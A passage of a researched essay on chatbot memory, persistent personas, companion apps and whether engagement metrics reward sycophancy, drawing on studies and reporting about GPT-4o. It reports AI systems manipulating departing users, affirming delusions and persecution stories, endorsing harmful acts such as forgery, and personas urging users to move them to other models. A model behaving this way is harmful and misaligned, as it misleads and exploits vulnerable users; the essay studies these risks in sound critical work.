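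The starting rates still have upper limits, because the improved rates cannot exceed 100%. If the 52% improvement is relative, the model previously responded safely in at most 66% of the harm-to-others cases (100/1.52). If it is in percentage points, the limit is 48%. For suicide and self-harm, the limits are 72% and 61%, respectively. Either way, ChatGPT had been failing in more than a quarter of these difficult cases a year after the Raine family's son died.

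OpenAI also had the notes graded in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is good but leaves room for errors, and a false note could lead the chatbot to treat a healthy person as suicidal or an angry one as dangerous. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes. This suggests that the notes didn't make those chats worse, but it also means that a company that chose its features by user preference would have had no reason to add them.

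### What to remember about a person in crisis

The safest note would probably record what the person said and when, without drawing a conclusion. "On 3 May Nora said she suspected her colleagues of monitoring her" gives the chatbot much less to build on in later replies than a statement that they are monitoring her. Writing notes this way would take almost no extra work, and researchers could test whether it helps by running Meta's probes with both kinds of profile.

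Deciding how long to keep a note is harder. If it expires after a day, the chatbot will miss most people whose danger lasts for weeks. If it lasts for a year, someone who has recovered may ask for help with a short story in which a character dies and get a crisis line number instead. OpenAI consulted psychiatrists and psychologists about when to write a note, how much earlier context to include and how long to use it, but it hasn't published their advice.

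These safety uses of context also raise a question of consent because, according to OpenAI, they continue when Memory is turned off and can apply in temporary chats. There is a good argument for this, since a safeguard that people can switch off may be missing when they need it most. But people may confide less in a chatbot that keeps a record of their worst moments whatever settings they choose. The help page explains how to correct or delete ordinary memories but describes no such controls for the safety notes. People should at least be able to find out when ChatGPT has recorded something wrong about them.

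Safety summaries would not have helped Nora, because they cover only self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI has said it might later use similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, but it has not mentioned delusions. Her belief would stay in ordinary memory, with nothing to mark it as a possible sign of illness.

For someone like Nora, less memory may be safer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that products could leave the profile out when a question calls for correction or disagreement. But the product would have to recognize such questions, and Nora's question about her laptop doesn't look like one. Jain and colleagues propose avoiding this problem by having the system also generate a reply without any personal context and compare the two. In Nora's case, that second reply would have been about storage space. The check would roughly double the cost of an answer, so a company might reserve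 it for replies that draw on something personal.

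## Personas that persist and companions designed for attachment

Memory can carry a character, as well as facts, into a new chat. If a chatbot has spent weeks answering as Orion, a devoted friend, a short note about this in its memory may be enough to bring Orion back in the next chat. Researchers and companies call such a character a persona, a term that covers its name, tone, attitudes and relation to the user. When a persona returns in a new conversation with the same user, any tendency it has to agree with the user returns too.

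### Three sources of a persona

Companies design some personas themselves. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's Model Behavior team gradually changed ChatGPT's voice from a "prudent robot" to a "warm, empathetic friend". Replika, an app that offers each user an artificial friend or partner, is marketed as the companion "who cares".

Users configure other personas. On Character.AI, people create characters for themselves and others to talk to. ChatGPT users can write standing instructions for how it should behave, and by late 2025 they could also choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly".

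A third kind of persona, one that no one wrote beforehand, emerges during conversation. A user asks the chatbot whether it has a name, it offers one, and the user starts using it. Each reply in that character makes the chatbot more likely to stay in character, just as earlier concessions make later ones more likely.

Before release, a company can test a persona it designed, but not a character that first appears at message 200 of one person's chat. The two categories overlap, though, because a user can save such a character as a set of instructions, and a model trained to be warm may take on intimate characters more easily.

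### How an emergent persona reaches a new chat

A persona can return only as text in the context, which comes from the product's memory, the user's custom instructions, or the user pasting it in.

In a hypothetical example, Theo has talked for a month to a chatbot that now calls itself Orion and claims to have woken up. He asks it for a one-page description of itself and pastes it at the top of a new chat. The page describes the character and shows how it writes, so the model will most likely continue in character, and the persona can return after one message. The new chat leaves out the hundreds of messages in which the persona developed, including any in which the model resisted it.

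Li and colleagues found in the laboratory that a persona in the system prompt fades within a few turns, but a persona can still last for months with a user who keeps correcting it. Theo would notice if Orion began to sound like ordinary ChatGPT, and he would probably tell it so.

Lopez (2025) gives the fullest first-hand description in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Lopez read hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and found personas with the same recurring themes of spirals, recursion and their own awakening. Users shared "seeds", short prompts meant to produce this type of persona, and "spores", files that define a particular persona so that it can be restored. Some users moved their persona to another company's model, often at the chatbot's suggestion. When Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, they produced something similar about half the time.

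Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April. Users attributed the surge to ChatGPT's memory upgrade of 10 April, but it began before the upgrade, so Lopez mainly blames the GPT-4o update of 27 March. This suggests that the model mattered more than memory at first, although memory could still have helped the personas last.

The post is good evidence that the pattern exists and that people can copy a persona by copying text, but poor evidence of how common the pattern is, because Lopez didn't draw a sample or publish a count and could only find people who posted in public. Lopez also had no comparison group for the list of risk factors, which includes heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism. The personas may also resemble each other because their users read the same forums, a possibility Lopez leaves open for at least some of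 their vocabulary.

The word "parasitic" is harder to defend. One commenter objected that people who believe an AI is sentient and in trouble will naturally try to help it, which is misguided altruism rather than infection. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post, notes that the parasite comparison has so far been mostly descriptive and raises the question of what it would predict. Theo's case can be explained by text that makes similar text more likely and a person who wants the character back, even if the persona has no aims of its own.

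People also disagree about whether a persona survives a change of model. The users Lopez describes treated theirs as portable. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes posts, collected after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, from users who insisted that theirs weren't. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Both groups can be right, because a character's description moves easily to another model, but how a particular model plays that character depends on its weights.

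### How a role competes with a safeguard

A model instructed to play a devoted partner generates what such a partner would be likely to write. It is likely to ask the user to stay when she says goodbye, and to take her side when she complains that her family doesn't understand her. Safety training sometimes encourages a different response, such as questioning a suspicion, suggesting a doctor or referring her to a crisis line. A crisis line referral also breaks the fiction that she is talking to someone who loves her.

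An example with invented numbers shows how the two can combine. Suppose a user claims that her sister is secretly turning everyone against her, and the ordinary assistant goes along with this 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the devoted role multiplies those odds by six, they become 6 to 9, and the chatbot goes along 40% of the time. A role can therefore make a safeguard fail much more often without disabling it.

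The effect depends on how the role is written. A companion could be both devoted and blunt, and some people would prefer that. The data site FlowingData summarizes a *New York Times* follow-up on Ayrin, a woman who had fallen in love with a ChatGPT persona. By the end of March she barely used it, though she was still paying $200 a month. She had found it overly agreeable after OpenAI's updates and wanted it to push back when she was wrong. She had also met a man she liked, so the flattery may not have been the main reason she used it less.

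Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested a much milder role than that of a devoted companion. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer style but preserve the content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and asked the original and warm versions of each model questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

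The warm versions' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the gap widened to 11.9 points. It was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question, and the warm versions were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm such beliefs. (The article's abstract speaks of 10 to 30 points, but most of the averages in its text are between 7 and 12.)

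Training can damage a model regardless of the style it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, terse rewrites of the same replies. The cold-trained models' error rates changed by between a 3-point rise and a 13-point fall. This makes warmth the likely cause of the warm models' higher error rates, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways. Instructing a model to be warm in the system prompt had a weaker and less consistent effect, but one model's accuracy still fell by up to 14 points when the user stated a wrong belief. Like system prompts, personas that users configure work through the context.

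The warmer models were no more likely to carry out plainly harmful requests, but they were less likely to correct people, and correction is the safeguard that someone with a delusion needs. A company that tests refusals, general knowledge and mathematics before releasing a warmer version could therefore miss this kind of drift.

OpenAI's claims about the warmer GPT-5 suggest that the trade-off may be avoidable. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. They asked only single questions, so their results don't show whether a warm model gets worse over a long conversation.

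### OpenAI and Replika

OpenAI had to deal with companion chatbots before it released ChatGPT. In 2020, Replika was using OpenAI's language model, and many Replika users were falling in love with their companions, according to Artem Rodichev, then the company's head of AI. When the app began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings, Steven Adler told Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

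Gretchen Krueger tested how OpenAI's technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some employees thought it was too risky to let Replika use the model. Others argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would lift that ban for adult users of ChatGPT.

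OpenAI therefore knew years before GPT-4o that people become attached to chatbots and that some of these people are ill. This makes it harder to argue that nobody could have expected users to become attached to ChatGPT, though it doesn't show that the company designed it to produce such attachment.

### What companions reply to a goodbye

Companion apps have a commercial reason to keep people talking, since most earn money from subscriptions, paid extras or advertising. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companions respond when a user says goodbye, which is when this interest conflicts most directly with the user's wishes. They had GPT-4o play a user and say goodbye after four exchanges, 200 times on each of six apps. Two people then judged whether the companion's reply to the goodbye was manipulative.

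| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Advertising | Paid extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | yes | yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | yes | yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | no | yes |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | no | yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | yes | yes |
| Flourish | 0% | no | no |

The replies most often suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the companion would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The rate across all 1,200 goodbyes was 31%.

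Flourish shows that a companion can let users leave. Profit alone does not fully explain the pattern among the other five. Chai, which has published its own experiments on raising retention, had the lowest rate of the five. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters, and at least on Character.AI, users write them. A clingy character there may reflect what its author wanted, although the company still decides which characters to promote and whether to let them plead with users to stay.

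The pleading came after only four exchanges, so it was there from the start and isn't drift.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with a polite farewell or one of five manipulative lines, chosen at random, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

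After the polite farewell, people stayed an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. The most effective line, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing," kept them for 98 seconds and 3.6 messages. The least effective, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", still kept them for 42 seconds. The paper's claim of "up to 14×" more engagement must refer to messages, because time rose at most about sixfold.

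The hint of a secret worked by making people curious, while the more controlling lines provoked angry replies. Many people were trying to be polite. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. In 75% of the conversations that continued after a manipulative line, the person said again that they wanted to leave. In another experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, so a company that uses them may lengthen conversations slightly but later lose customers.

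The participants had talked to Jessie for 15 minutes and were being paid. Someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year might stay much longer, or might have learned to ignore its pleas. People also say goodbye more often when they are more involved, so the most attached users give a companion the most chances to plead with them to stay. Between 11% and 23% of the real conversations in the study included a farewell, but more than half of the longest ones did.

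Manipulative goodbyes merely annoy most people, but they become a safety problem when the user is trying to leave for a good reason, such as to sleep or call a friend. De Freitas and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a small share of companion users disclosed mental health crises, and the chatbots often responded inadequately or harmfully.

### A month with a relationship-seeking model

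Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied attachment over a longer period. They wanted to vary how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship while keeping everything else the same. To do this, they found a direction v in the internal state of Llama 3.1 70B that corresponds to friendliness, self-disclosure and claims of feeling, and replaced each state h with

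h + λv

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the model is intensely personal, at λ = 0 it behaves as usual, and at λ = −1 it is cold and formal. The method resembles the activation capping that Lu and colleagues used to keep models close to the assistant character, except that it can push in either direction.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five doses. Participants talked to their model about either personal matters or politics for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. All ratings were on scales from 0 to 100.

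In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the relationship-seeking models and warmed to the relationship-avoiding ones. They never found the relationship-seeking models more helpful. Yet these models left people 6 points sadder at the end of conversations and, after the month, about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. People's sense that the model understood them declined over the same weeks.

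Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern known from addiction research. They found it in 23% of participants. They estimate that one additional person develops it for every 23 who talk to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, a difference of about 4 percentage points. Among people who also discussed personal matters, they estimate one for every 11.

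The finding is fragile. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose the model, and being sad about an ending is different from being dependent. The study also required participants to return every weekday, so it measured what they said they wanted, not whether they would have come back on their own. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their model, but this was about equally common with relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models.

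Appeal and attachment were both highest at a relationship-seeking dose of about 0.5, and the most effusive model put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking, with the typical 2025 model at about 0.28. If that trend continues, ordinary assistants will move closer to the level at which people become most attached.

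Memory had surprisingly little effect. Half the participants used a model that could draw on their earlier chats, and they clearly noticed, but this didn't change how much they liked the model. Memory made the model seem more like a friend by only 3 points, compared with 14 for relationship-seeking behavior. People felt that relationship-seeking models knew them better, even when the models had no memory of earlier chats. This weakens the case that memory by itself creates attachment, though a few hours of conversation over a month give a model much less to draw on than a year of daily personal conversations.

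### Relief from loneliness

Companions also help some people. In earlier work, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieves loneliness, largely because people feel heard. In one of their studies, participants talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites interviews with 18 Replika users who found the relationship rewarding and valued being accepted without judgment.

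The month-long British experiment found no such benefit. Relationship-seeking models slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the weeks, and by the end the models had made no detectable difference to loneliness, depression or general wellbeing. People who discussed personal matters ended the month in marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, apparently because discussing politics had helped.

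These results conflict less than they seem to. The British experiment mostly compared one kind of chatbot with another, so it can't show that a companion is no better than being alone. It also recruited a cross-section of the public, most of whom aren't very lonely. A companion may well comfort a lonely person in the moment without making her less lonely a month later, and she might still reasonably want that comfort.

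The benefit may not require the features that cause the most concern. Feeling heard depends on attention and acceptance, and a chatbot can offer both without begging the user to stay or confirming a false belief. No study described here has followed lonely people over several months to compare an affectionate companion that disagrees when it should with one that doesn't.

Many people who use AI for companionship or emotional support don't use companion apps. In a survey before the British experiment, 33% of participants said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and only 5% used products made for companionship.

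### GPT-4o and the users who wanted it back

GPT-4o is the hardest case because the same qualities seem to have comforted some people and harmed others. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, until OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. Many users found it cold and said they had lost a friend. They protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

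In April, complaints led OpenAI to withdraw a version that flattered people too much, and in August they led it to bring back a model with weaker safeguards. A company learns from complaints what its most vocal users dislike, which may be the flattery or the correction of it.

Lai read 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the August protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% said they depended on it for work. More than half fitted none of the study's categories, and attachment appeared in about two thirds of the rest. The posts came from only 381 accounts. People who write in public to save a model are also likely to be more attached to it than the average user, and may exaggerate for effect.

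Many posts were more about users' power than their attachment to the model. Posts that described the change as "forced" on users were over three times as likely as most others to make demands about rights, though only 31 posts used language that strong. Wu found a similar pattern in a much larger collection of 61,846 posts up to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. A post could count under two of these reasons. Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in question.

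*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests reading the movement as a grief reaction rather than a rational judgment about lost abilities. Grief was clearly a large part of it, but a writer whose work depended on GPT-4o's style or a subscriber who had paid for a choice of models also had a practical complaint. The paper also mentions a researcher's warning that attachment is itself a safety concern, because attached users will resist the withdrawal of an unsafe model. The events of August support that warning. Lopez wonders whether GPT-4o inspired the campaign deliberately, but users' attachment can make a model hard to withdraw even if the model did nothing deliberate.

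After OpenAI restored the model, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in September 2025 that the system could switch to another model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. This was a compromise between preserving the persona and protecting users. Attached users might find that their companion changed character just when they were upset.

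OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement on 29 January 2026 and carried it out on 13 February. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much, leaves behind lawsuits and delusion* reports that OpenAI's official reason was declining use, with only 0.1% of users still choosing the model each day. It also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials said in internal meetings that they had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer models.

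Most users couldn't have chosen GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers, so the 0.1% figure should be read with care. Given the size of ChatGPT's audience, 0.1% could still be several hundred thousand people a day.

Some GPT-4o users say the model kept them alive. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the *Journal* that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and that he cried when he learned it was being retired. Nobody can check what would have happened to him without it. The same is true of most testimony that GPT-4o caused a crisis, including many of the roughly 300 cases of chatbot-related delusion collected by the Human Line Project, a support group, so it would be inconsistent to believe one kind of testimony and dismiss the other. Altman said in October 2025 that some users loved the model and that it was harming others.

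These accounts can't show whether GPT-4o saved more people than it harmed, because neither group is a representative sample. But we can judge whether OpenAI should have kept the model without knowing that. It is better to compare GPT-4o with a model that would have been just as kind to Estrella that night and would also have questioned a delusion. The experiments on warmth suggest that building such a model takes deliberate work, but not that it is impossible.

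The way a company withdraws a persona also affects users' safety. Users of Replika and of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down, described their losses in terms of death, and some Soulmate users tried to recreate their companion on another service. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist with a ChatGPT persona called Jayce, feared that GPT-4o's retirement could lead to suicides. OpenAI gave users about two weeks' notice and published advice on coping with the change.

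Lai proposes archives, optional access to old models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. Carrying over parts of the relationship would have helped someone like Estrella. But if a companion has spent a year confirming a user's delusion that he is being watched, the delusion would carry over too, unless the new model treats the old persona's account of him as possibly wrong.

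## Do retention metrics reward validation?

GPT-4o had unusually devoted users and unusually weak safeguards, and OpenAI's critics think this was no coincidence. In their view, a company that tries to bring people back will end up with a chatbot that tells them they are right. Their argument has five premises:

1. Companies track how often users return, and act on what they find.
2. Users prefer replies that validate them, or return more often to a chatbot that gives such replies.
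3. This preference influences which models companies train and release.
4. The resulting validation weakens safeguards and doesn't merely flatter.
5. People who keep returning are not necessarily better off.

If all five premises are true, engagement optimization causes safety drift even if nobody at the company wants it to. But strong evidence for one can't make up for a gap in another. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%.

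### What OpenAI measures

Meta and Chai Research have published papers on how they made their chatbots more engaging, so the dispute about tracking mainly concerns OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed Nick Turley, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to develop products that make money. In early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley said this was controversial because colleagues used to judging demonstrations by how impressive they were didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure.

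In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four of them, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

A company could meet a target for daily users without making its chatbot more validating. Suppose 800 million people each use ChatGPT three days a week, an average of about 343 million users a day. OpenAI could add 5% by attracting 40 million new weekly users with the same habits, or by getting existing users to open ChatGPT an average of 3.15 days a week. Better search results might achieve either. The memo is awkward for OpenAI because it came with a complaint about the safer model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't list the memo's other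 goals, so it may also have included a safety target.

OpenAI kept pushing for growth. In December, Altman declared a "code red" and delayed work on advertising and other projects to speed up improvements to ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). The company still missed its internal target of 1 billion weekly active ChatGPT users, according to Techmeme's *OpenAI missed an internal goal of reaching 1B weekly active ChatGPT users* (2026).

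OpenAI acknowledges that it watches return visits, which it treats as one sign that ChatGPT is useful. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three weeks before the Raine lawsuit, it called its aim "healthy engagement" and wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It added that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. In OpenAI's view, its interests match its users' because people whom ChatGPT really helps will subscribe for the long term.

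Return visits can be a sign that a chatbot is useful. Most people who return to ChatGPT every day probably do so because it helps them with their work or homework. But people also return to things that don't help them, such as horoscopes. Return visits are good evidence of usefulness only if useless or harmful replies don't also bring people back, and the critics argue that they do.

OpenAI's other criterion, whether users leave having done what they came for, has a similar problem. If a man wants ChatGPT to confirm his suspicion that his neighbours are spying on him, and it does, the conversation meets that criterion.

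### Subscriptions and advertising

Defenders of OpenAI can reply that it should have no interest in conversations that go on all night, because a subscriber pays the same fee however much they use ChatGPT, while OpenAI pays for the computing power behind every reply.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and each reply costs the company one cent. An occasional user who gets 300 replies a month brings in $17 after costs, a regular user with 600 brings in $14, and someone with 3,000 loses the company $10. But occasional users are more likely to cancel. If a fifth of them cancel each month, they stay for five months on average and bring in $85 each. If only a twentieth of regular users cancel each month, they stay for 20 months on average and bring in $280 each.

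The most profitable customer in this example comes back often and doesn't stay long, which fits what OpenAI says it measures. The reply counts against the claim that OpenAI profits from very long conversations, but OpenAI could still profit from habit. A company can't easily encourage a habit in most of its users without encouraging excess in a few. Even users who lose the company money can be worth having while it is raising capital. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI is under enormous pressure to justify its valuation, which means continually increasing how many people use and pay for ChatGPT.

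Advertising weakens the reply further. In February 2026 OpenAI was preparing to show ads to some American users, according to CNA's *OpenAI CEO says ChatGPT back to over 10% monthly growth, CNBC reports*. Income Magazine's *Sam Altman anunţă creşterea ChatGPT* adds that OpenAI promised to label the ads, place them below the answers and keep them from influencing what ChatGPT writes. The company expected ads to bring in less than half of its future revenue.

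If each reply in the example earned two cents from advertising, a free user with 3,000 replies a month would bring in $30 after costs instead of losing $30. Advertising therefore gives OpenAI a new reason to want more conversation, even if it keeps its promise that advertisements won't influence the answers. That promise only covers the worry that ChatGPT might recommend a sponsor's product.

Still, advertising can't explain the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which came about ten months before it. Advertising also doesn't reliably predict how a chatbot behaves. Of the five commercial companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested, the two that pleaded most often with departing users carried advertising, but so did the one that pleaded least often.

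### Whether people return to a chatbot that agrees with them

The best experimental evidence on what users want comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behavior. The disputes came from the Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues also used, where users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In the third, 800 participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their past with a chatbot set up to either endorse or disapprove of their behavior.

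In the live conversations, the sycophantic chatbot left people 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to make amends. But they rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and said they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so many would presumably have said no if a company had asked them whether its chatbot flattered them.

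Because Cheng and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random, the endorsement must have caused these differences. But participants only said what they would do, and nobody checked whether they did it. Those stated intentions are not enough to support Cheng and colleagues' claim that the feature that causes harm "also drives engagement". A preference after one conversation also may not last, since Kirk and colleagues found that much of the appeal of a relationship-seeking model wore off within a month.

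The other limit is that every participant got either endorsement or disapproval. None got a reply that took their feelings seriously and then asked how things looked to the other person. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition partly because people often read neutral replies as agreement. The 13% could therefore mostly reflect a dislike of being told off, and a chatbot that disagreed tactfully might lose much less.

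There is less evidence on actual return visits. Four OpenAI employees told the *New York Times* that users came back more often to HH, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but nobody has published the size of the difference. HH also differed in other ways from the versions it was compared with, so sycophancy may not explain the result. OpenAI has measured sycophancy in A/B tests, so it could largely settle the question by checking whether users returned more often to the more sycophantic versions.

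### What people choose when they compare replies

If people generally prefer agreement, the comparison datasets that companies train on should show it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked this at Meta in three such datasets, using the grader from their other experiments to score how far each reply agreed with the user. They then compared how often the preferred reply agreed more than the rejected one with how often it agreed less. The last column of the table covers only moral or interpersonal claims the grader had marked as invalid.

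| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap in points | Gap on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

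The overall preference for agreement is modest. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of the preference was also for warranted agreement. On valid factual claims, the gap in favor of agreement was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment, each above the dataset's average. A model should learn to agree with users when they are right.

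Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. That is fair for the three datasets together, but the critics' argument is about users, and only Chatbot Arena records the choices of people who came with their own questions. Agreement with invalid moral claims also did best there, by 23.4 points. The preference for agreement grew with the stakes in Chatbot Arena, from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones, but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. A company that relies on its own users' choices therefore has more reason to worry about rewarding flattery than one that pays trained annotators.

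There are reasons to be cautious about the 23.4-point figure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, and a figure based on only about 100 could be off by more than 10 points in either direction. The two replies in each Chatbot Arena comparison usually came from different models. If the model that writes better also agrees more, its wins will look like a preference for agreement. The researchers also didn't train a model on these choices, so they can't say how much sycophancy such data would produce.

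### Thumbs-up for conversations that mislead

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied the ratings that users of Anthropic's Claude gave their own conversations. They looked for "disempowerment", in which a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. In some conversations, Claude affirmed elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". In others, it called a user's partner "toxic" or wrote messages that the user sent word for word.

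A language model classified more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment than to conversations on average. The pattern was similar across subjects.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had already happened. The share of thumbs-up was again above average when users had adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their values, often because they regretted it. Some, for example, had sent a message written by Claude and then felt that "it wasn't me". Ratings therefore have the same weakness as complaints, which rarely come from people whose false beliefs a chatbot has confirmed.

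Users chose whether to give these ratings, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have liked a recipe at the start but not a conspiracy theory at the end. The study also can't show how the same people would have rated a more candid conversation. Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality was also rare, appearing in fewer than one in a thousand conversations in a separate sample of 1.5 million.

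### From users' choices to a released model

A company doesn't have to pass its users' preferences on to its models. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model (a reward model trained on human choices) that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 360 invented prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model pick the best from larger and larger groups. The share of disempowering replies changed little, so the preference model neither reproduced nor corrected the bias that the researchers had found in the thumbs data.

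OpenAI seems to have trained its model more directly on users' choices. The *Wall Street Journal* report *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* describes how the company trained GPT-4o on comparisons that ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way didn't do much better on internal tests of science or reasoning, so users were probably responding to something other than ability. Some employees warned against overusing these signals, but the model's success led engineers to keep relying on them.

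If the *Journal* is right, OpenAI was already training on what users preferred before it added the thumbs signal in April 2025, though that particular signal may have been new.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to continue. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that people inside the company credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. In his "code red" memo of December 2025, Altman asked employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to Magzter's reprint of the *Journal* report. He believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of this kind of training and could now benefit from the increase in use. This is the clearest sign so far that OpenAI connected training on user preferences with growth, and that it wanted more of both after the failure in April. However, the account comes largely from unnamed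 sources, and "better use" could also mean filtering out the flattery.

The strongest evidence against the critics is that OpenAI, a company under commercial pressure, evidently made its chatbot less sycophantic and continued to grow. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, from October 2026, reports that the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. OpenAI's own figures show a large fall in sycophancy after GPT-4o. Over the same period, ChatGPT grew from about 800 million weekly users to more than 900 million. Fortune (2026) reports that the later GPT-5.2 also had guardrails that discouraged the relationships people had formed with GPT-4o, despite complaints from GPT-4o's remaining users.

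ChatGPT might have grown faster with a more flattering model. Turley's complaint about the safer version suggests he feared this, and OpenAI did miss its target of a billion weekly users. But Google's Gemini app had passed 750 million monthly users by the end of 2025, so competition could explain the shortfall equally well.

### Validation as a weakened safeguard

If user preferences do make chatbots more validating, the chatbots might endorse harmful acts as well as give irritating compliments. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. On average, the models endorsed the act in 47% of cases.

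This figure excludes replies that neither clearly endorsed the act nor clearly disapproved of it. The typical model took a clear side on only about 1,432 of the statements, so outright endorsements made up roughly a tenth of all replies. That is far less than half, but it is still a lot of encouragement for acts such as forgery.

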